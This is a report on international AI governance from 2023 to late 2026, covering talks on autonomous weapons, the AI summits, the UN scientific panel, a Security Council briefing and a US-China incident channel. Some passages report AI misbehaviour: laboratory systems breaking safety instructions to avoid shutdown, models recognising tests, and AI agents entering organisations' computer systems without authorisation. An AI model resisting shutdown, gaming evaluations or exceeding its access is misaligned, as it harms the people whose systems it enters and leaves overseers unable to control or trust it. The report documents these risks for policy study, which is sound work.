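In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations with a one-year deadline. They wanted negotiators to settle the remaining disputes instead of holding another round of discussions. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the Seventh Review Conference, then offered a slower timetable.

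| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, with a report to the 2031 review conference | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Conference decision | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

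Russia called talks on restrictions "premature", according to WFTV's *Killer drones face a reckoning as UN conference of nations considers rules*. Israel also opposed any binding rule, and several American allies took a similar view less prominently. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account based on The Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. It reports that China, Iran and Ukraine supported a protocol or were open to one.

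China's position is the least certain of these. The country had abstained in the First Committee three weeks earlier, and the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde called its approach a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

### Five days in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a video message from António Guterres, who called for a binding agreement. Russia then objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The parties therefore could not adopt an agenda, and the president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, suspended the meeting before noon. Six hours later he was still looking for a solution, and a Russian delegate assured him of Russia's "full, positive and constructive support".

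Russia accused the European Union of "irresponsible behaviour". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia's procedural objection moved most of the week's work into informal meetings behind closed doors. Infocom, a Greek news site, reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of the dispute.

By Friday night the delegates were past their deadline and still meeting. Agence France-Presse saw a draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol", according to *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, HeadTopics' repost of the agency's report. The protocol would essentially have written down how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons and added new rules where appropriate. This was already a large concession to governments that thought existing law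 sufficient.

Thöni told reporters afterwards that some delegations, which he did not name, had still objected to the word "negotiate". The participants replaced it. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the new word as "develop", while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* gives the English term as "elaborate". The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after a night of argument over a few words.

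Under the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument will set out how the principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out, as 日本時事新聞 explains. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, it must recommend, also by consensus, the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

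The document also records that the parties at the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and did not formally review how the convention was working. It does not name the states that objected.

### An achievement or a delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She conceded that Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open", A News reported. Thöni thought the agreement proved that multilateral diplomacy could still produce results in a deeply divided world. One diplomat from a country that favours new law found the agreement disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

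The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate for less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources", so it probably did not welcome this one.

The successive mandates give some support to both views:

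| Year | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the subject at an informal meeting |
| 2016 | Continue in a formal expert group |
| 2021 | "Elaborate" possible measures |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | "Elaborate" the instrument and recommend its legal form |

The group has made progress by moving from discussing a problem to drafting a text, but this took thirteen years, and the 2021 mandate already included the word "elaborate". The conference decided nothing on the question that matters most to the treaty's supporters. The United States did not get its five-year timetable, but it got the short meetings it had proposed and kept open the possibility of a voluntary document. The 2028 recommendation needs consensus, so the United States and Russia will each still be able to block a call for a binding protocol.

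A slower process might still be worthwhile if it keeps the leading military powers involved. Japan argued in 2024 that rules would work only if the states with advanced technology took part. A protocol without the United States, Russia or North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours. That is a good reason to seek their agreement, but two more years in the same group may not secure it. Meanwhile, the technology is spreading. Activists cited by CNA say armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet in large numbers. Rules may become harder to agree on once many armies depend on such weapons.

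### Plenty of attention, and no treaty mandate

Lack of attention is a poor explanation for this result, since autonomous weapons had an expert group, a deadline from the Secretary-General, General Assembly resolutions and a written proposal from seven governments. Money was not a serious obstacle either, as ten days of meetings cost $348,700 according to the final document. At their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted only 31 minutes, the parties still scheduled two more weeks of expert talks, according to another Reaching Critical Will report.

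Russia's objection to observers used up much of the conference. The missing agenda and review are therefore better evidence of obstruction than of neglect.

The voting rule mattered a great deal, because 98 states would probably have been enough to start treaty negotiations by majority vote. But the objecting governments, which include some of the leading developers of the weapons, could then have stayed out, as with the test ban. Some observers now want states to prepare to negotiate outside the convention, but the objecting governments could stay out of that process too.

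Rivalry explains the stalled talks better than inattention does, though the dispute was not between the United States and Russia, which both wanted to keep more freedom to develop the weapons. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, all American allies, also preferred a voluntary agreement. Opposition to a treaty seems to follow a country's military stake in the technology more closely than its place in a contest between major powers. Rivalry partly creates that stake, since governments want the weapons because they expect others to have them.

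Ukraine does not fit this pattern well. It relies heavily on drones in its war with Russia, and limits on autonomy could hurt it more than almost any other country, yet it was open to a protocol. It may have believed that rules would restrain Russia too. It may also have judged that supporting a protocol carried no risk, because Russia was certain to object. China could have made the same judgment.

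Accounts of the last night differ on how isolated Russia was. An anonymous diplomat told Agence France-Presse that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Other diplomats said that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The American paper of 4 November makes it doubtful that the United States would have agreed to a treaty mandate even without Russia's resistance. As with the biological weapons protocol in 2001, one government's open refusal meant that the others never had to reveal what they would have accepted.

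## AI at the summits and the UN, 2023 to July 2026

While the expert group in Geneva dealt with autonomous weapons, governments discussed civilian AI at a series of summits, whose hosts chose the guests and themes, and at the UN, where every member state could take part. The summits began in 2023 with a warning of catastrophic harm, but by early 2026 they had largely moved on to growth and access. The UN appointed a scientific panel in February 2026, and the panel's first report discussed the dangers again.

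### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misused them or failed to control them. The signatories accepted no limits, but they supported a scientific report on AI safety, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led.

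At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a more specific statement. It described two severe risks: models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. The ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for such risks before the next summit. China took part in their talks but did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below them.

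At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They praised the earlier work on safety but set no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain, by contrast, said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

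The declaration from India's February 2026 summit attracted the most signatures. Published counts range from 86 countries and two international organisations (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026) to 91 countries and organisations (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*), probably because some signed late. All the G7 countries endorsed the declaration (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026), and so did China. The declaration's seven pillars include economic growth, science, wider access to AI resources and secure, trusted systems (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

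| Summit | Who signed | Catastrophic risk | Innovation and development | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | An explicit warning | Secondary, with some mention of help for developing countries | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Ministers named weapons and loss of oversight | On a par with safety | China, on the ministers' statement |
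| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | No warning; praise for earlier safety work | The main subject | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries or more | Security and trust, mainly as a basis for AI's benefits | The main subject | No leading AI power |

The New Delhi signatories called secure AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", which few governments would dispute. The signatories made no concrete commitments, Daily Sabah reported, which may explain why the Trump administration signed a year after refusing to in Paris. The United States also had something to gain from India. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of chips and other technology.

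The companies' promises changed too. In New Delhi they made two voluntary commitments, on sharing information about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. Better testing could matter a good deal to people who do not use English. But neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which the Seoul promise was meant to do.

### Two resolutions and a compact

The UN Security Council discussed AI before any of the summits took place. Britain held the Council's presidency in July 2023 and convened the Council's first meeting on the subject on 18 July. Guterres said he would welcome a new UN body for AI, modelled on organisations such as the IAEA. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the invited experts, spoke of a risk of human extinction. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right forum, and the meeting ended without a decision.

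The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, then each took a resolution to the General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March 2024, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July with American support, was about helping developing countries build AI capacity.

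Neither government had to give up much. The American text presented unsafe AI mainly as a possible obstacle to development. The Chinese text called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. This wording was presumably aimed at American restrictions on advanced chip sales, but it did not require the United States to lift them.

Both resolutions applied only to the non-military domain. This probably made agreement easier, because it excluded the uses of AI in which the major powers had most to lose. It also left even the most dangerous military uses out of the Assembly's main texts on AI.

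In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact alongside the Pact for the Future. They decided to create an independent scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on governing it. They also promised to cooperate on technical standards and asked for options to finance AI capacity in developing countries. Like the pact, the Compact is not binding, and Chatham House reports criticism that negotiators sought consensus at the lowest common denominator. They left the design of the panel and the dialogue to later negotiations, which Spain and Costa Rica led and which took another eleven months.

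### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The General Assembly settled the design on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. Its resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up a panel that summarises research and a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss policy:

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
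|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss international cooperation and share experience |
| Participants | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| Output | A report each year, and shorter briefs on particular themes | Up to two days of meetings a year, and a summary by the co-chairs |
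| Limits | No policy prescriptions, and no military AI | No power to make rules, and no military AI |

Negotiators tightened the military exclusion during drafting. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" only described the Compact. By the 17 July revision, the phrase limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording.

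Anyone could apply to join the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, taking account of expertise, region, gender and levels of technological development, and the General Assembly appointed them. The AP reported that he drew the list from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

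Countries disagreed over how much governments should be involved in the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, although Oweke points out that four of its members work mainly for large American ones.

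At the IPCC, the climate science panel, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, and an assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel must report every year and does not need governments' approval, so no government can remove a warning it dislikes. But governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in writing, and a yearly schedule leaves less time for checking.

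Under the resolution, the Dialogue is meant to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. Safe and trustworthy AI is the first of its seven listed topics; others include capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. The Dialogue comes closest to negotiation in 2027, when the co-chairs are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens that September, when members may also decide whether to continue both bodies. The Assembly gave neither body its own budget, so staff support has to come from existing UN resources, and donors can add voluntary contributions.

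### 117 votes to 2

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. The following month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. On 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel, the American delegate requested a recorded vote.

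The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

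Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The United States, she said, would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

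Because the panel may not prescribe policy, it cannot dictate it, and the American objection makes more sense as a worry about what such a panel might lead to, much like the resistance to a UN study of solar geoengineering in 2019. The American objection is also unusually direct evidence for the rivalry explanation, because the delegate herself gave competition as a reason for keeping the UN out.

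Uruguay replied on behalf of the Group of 77 and China. Its delegate recalled the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks that guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance. She said that well-governed AI could improve public services, education and health care, and she regretted the request for a vote. China also spoke separately, urging the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

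Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and other countries, asked the experts to uphold "the scientific excellence and independence of the Panel". Britain wanted them to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, which the resolution had not set. The European governments thus wanted an authoritative scientific source. The Group of 77 also wanted a say in how AI develops and help in using it.

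### American and Chinese alternatives

Both major powers were meanwhile building their own groups. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for a discussion at the Brookings Institution, that Pax Silica had 24 signatories after a second meeting in June 2026. At that meeting, the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth.

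China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which stressed equal rights for all countries to develop AI. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a partner that helps countries build their own AI rather than an exclusive club. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

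Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the organisation as mainly for show, with no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. Several also doubted Pax Silica, because it had no public plan and little money. Both groups offer members technology or access to markets, and neither has asked them to limit what they build.

American policy takes some account of severe risks. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. The order expressly rules out a licensing system. The administration apparently accepts that some models need early scrutiny, but wants to arrange this itself.

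### The panel on severe risks

The panel first met in March 2026, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published its findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Much of the report deals with development, jobs, languages and children's rights, but the members warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They reported broad agreement on the text, though not every member necessarily endorsed every point.

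One danger is that advanced models may let people with little expertise carry out cyberattacks, fraud or harmful work in biotechnology. The panel's evidence was strongest on hacking. Anthropic's model Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. After Mozilla began using such models, monthly security fixes in its Firefox browser rose from 20 or 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The fixes made Firefox safer, but an attacker with the same model could look for the same flaws.

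The panel was less certain about biological weapons. It found that AI was reducing the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic were poorly understood.

The other main danger is loss of control. AI agents pursue goals with little supervision, and according to one study the panel cites, the length of the software tasks they can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models were also getting better at recognising tests, so a good test result might be weak evidence of how a model behaves in use.

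These findings show that nobody can yet guarantee control, but they do not show that a catastrophe is likely. Laboratory tests often put a model in a situation designed to provoke the behaviour, and its developers may fix a fault before release. Bengio kept to this narrower claim when he presented the report, saying that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users" (United Nations, 2026). Ressa went further and called the risks to societies, security and "to our species" too high.

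The panel came close to the limits of its mandate in places. Its members wrote that rapid international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and countries, and called a UN-based forum "one promising option" for regular talks with AI developers. They did not formally recommend either. They also left out military AI, including any military use of chemical and biological technologies, though they could still discuss criminal uses of AI, such as an attack on a power station.

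They also described a dilemma over timing. Governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. An annual report eases this somewhat, and the panel can issue briefs in between. But the first themes the panel listed were the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, not loss of control.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue opened on 6 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Even Guterres, the strongest advocate for action on severe risks, divided his speech among several causes. He called for a system of global governance and renewed his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons, but he also proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries,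 and a switch to renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030.

The organisers had spent six months consulting governments and others, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The figures do not show how far rich and poor countries differed. But most UN members are developing countries, so their priorities would dominate any simple count.

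The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Commission's representative called for a credible scientific baseline and warned, like the panel, against a race to the bottom. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, wanted existing promises put into practice, "backed by financing & measurable progress" (South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)).

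The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI promises a great deal for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and cooperation.
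- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four agreed areas is about loss of control or catastrophic misuse, although delegates had just heard the panel's report. The omission does not prove that they dismissed the report, because co-chairs looking for agreement tend to leave out whatever delegates disagree about. But the summary will inform the consultations on priorities in 2027, which will start with severe risks missing from the agreed areas. The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

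### Whether safety was displaced

Safety was the main theme at Bletchley Park in 2023 and one of several in New Delhi in 2026. It may have lost attention to development and competition. Or the agenda may have had to be broader because most governments would not have come for safety alone.

The idea that development was included to win support fits the UN fairly well. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. A resolution only about losing control of frontier models would have offered them little, since companies in the United States and China make almost all those models. By including development, the Assembly created a panel with a mandate to assess risks, and the panel's warnings then reached delegations from 163 countries. Excluding military uses was probably also a concession, though to different governments.

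This explanation fits the summits less well. Only ten countries, nearly all of them rich, signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and they had already put innovation and inclusion beside safety. In Paris, the American vice-president made the sharpest attack on safety as a theme. The G7 leaders who met at Évian in June 2026 did not need developing countries' votes either. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' discussions of AI centred on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. Chatham House attributes the change in Europe to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and the wish for growth. It also says the British government put American investment ahead of the regulation it had promised.

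The ministers' plan for risk thresholds is the clearest case of displacement. It had a deadline and the support of 27 countries, but the Paris statement left it out. Otherwise, later governments dropped less policy than the change in tone suggests, because the Bletchley declaration had contained a strong warning but no restrictions.

The United States and China kept attending discussions of global AI governance, and the UN set up two new bodies. Chatham House's argument that competition between the two countries has brought discussion to a standstill is therefore overstated, but it is accurate about limits on AI. No summit declaration or General Assembly resolution between 2023 and July 2026 required a state to give up any AI system or let anyone inspect one. Chatham House expects China to refuse any verification that would give outsiders access to its models, and sees no incentive for the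 United States to restrict its companies by treaty.

The broader agenda did not gain the support of the United States. Capacity-building is aimed at countries that want better access to AI, and the United States already has that access, with about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

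## AI safety in the Security Council and between Washington and Beijing, late 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI entered several organisations' computer systems without authorisation, including those of the software platform Hugging Face and an Australian government site for health statistics. That September, governments discussed controlling AI in the General Assembly, in the Security Council and at a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, but only the summit produced an agreement.

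### What the speeches asked for

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that only five delegations had done so four years earlier. The incidents cannot explain all of this increase, because the earlier debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A comparison with September 2025 would better show what the summer of 2026 added.

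Speakers who mention AI are not necessarily asking for safety rules. The UN's summary of the debate listed control, accountability and equitable access, and a government that wants access may worry more about being left behind than about losing control. Guterres had been similarly broad days before the session, when he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". President Trump, whose speech is presumably one of the 128, raised AI to reject "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" it. He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

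The incidents had a more specific effect on the UN's scientific panel, which published a short brief on the risks of AI agents as the Assembly opened. In July the panel had not listed loss of control among the first themes for its briefs.

### Loss of control comes before the Security Council

France, which held the Security Council presidency in September, convened a ministerial briefing on AI on the 23rd. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023, at a 2024 meeting chaired by the American secretary of state, and at a ministerial debate in September 2025, as United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* records. Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* counts only the 2023 meeting, calling the briefing the second time that AI had formally been on the Council's agenda. The focus on safety was new, and the Center on International Cooperation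 describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on the risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

The Council's responsibility is international peace and security, so France had to explain why the Council should deal with a largely commercial technology. France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry available to more people, which adds to threats the Council already handles. This argument works better for misuse than for loss of control, although an AI agent that breaks into another country's systems could easily start an international dispute. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that both risks were too serious to leave to economy and technology ministries.

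French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said the world should regulate AI as it had regulated the atom, according to *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* (2026), a report in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed.

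Four invited speakers briefed the Council. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had been expected too, according to Global Times, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting does not list them among the speakers. The four made these main requests:

| Speaker | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system; agreements that promote AI which is safe by design |
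| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast reporting of incidents; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; systems for evaluation and verification; common tests; incident reporting |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; open-source models |

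Bengio went furthest, calling for licences (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The company heads asked for less, although Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" but said the risks were bigger than any one company. Both may have had commercial reasons as well as a concern for safety, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, while a common standard would slow them all.

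Governments would probably find Amodei's proposed ban the easiest request to accept, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits making biological weapons by any means. His request for verification, which would let states assess what the most capable models could do, was harder to accept, and the convention itself still has no inspections.

Delangue was the most critical of how others described the danger. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes his objection to "fear-based narratives" and his view that the "biggest risk" is unequal access to powerful AI. That view suits his company, whose platform distributes open models, but he also gave an example of how limits meant to stop attackers can hinder defenders. He said that Hugging Face had defended itself that summer with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had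 more restrictions.

### How the governments answered

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted international bodies to share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His point about understanding is a fair objection to writing detailed rules too early, but it is also a good argument for an international scientific panel, which the United States had voted against appointing in February.

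China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, mainly through the UN, and for people to keep the final decision over military uses of AI. Much of his speech was about access. In Xinhua's summary, he defends every country's right to choose its own AI products and criticises exclusive "small circles" in technology, a complaint presumably aimed at American chip restrictions and groups such as Pax Silica. China welcomed UN governance much more than the United States did, but none of the proposals in the summary would oblige China to hold back a model or admit inspectors.

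Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that governments could not leave it to companies to prevent disasters. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The United States had already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

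The Council meeting produced no international agreement or common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's Polish report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. The Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or a statement. France had arranged only a briefing, and either the United States or Russia could have vetoed a resolution that set international controls.

The subject came up repeatedly that autumn. In October the Council debated new technology and security at sea, where Fu mentioned the risk of losing control of autonomous systems, as the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported. At another debate, on settling conflicts during rapid technological change, Guterres asked for agreed basic standards and eventually a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc*).

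### One agreement in two versions

Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit that same week. Before the talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Late on 25 September the White House nevertheless announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government published its own version the next day, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

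| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
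| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people in almost every field. Trump uses the term for AI as a whole. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The wording could matter if one government later argued that an incident with an ordinary AI system did not belong in a channel for superintelligence.

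The governments also seemed to disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Kratsios responded to the agreement by repeating that dialogue must not turn into global governance (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and said the UN should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Both governments could accept the agreement because it did not commit them to either course.

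The agreement does not limit what either country may build or provide for inspections. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments announced it together with faster work on military crisis communications. It has more in common with that work than with an arms treaty. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That hotline was also a way to clear up misunderstandings and did not reduce either country's weapons.

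### What a working channel would need

Neither Washington nor Beijing said what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what each would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The channel agreed in September covers only the contact between the two governments. If an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, the company would first have to notice the intrusion and tell its own government. American officials would have to decide whether it was serious enough to report, and find someone in Beijing who could understand the technical details and act on them. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

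Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, thinks both countries would first need systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, a government could pass on only the incidents it happened to hear about. The Australian case suggests how long disclosure might take. The agent entered the government's site in June, and the prime minister disclosed it on 23 September, the day of the Council meeting, though his government may have known for some time.

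The governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo expects an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country to be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the warning might come after the damage. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She thinks any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

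The channel would also need technical staff, whom Triolo would place in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would staff each end. A diplomat could deliver a message quickly but might not be able to answer questions about it.

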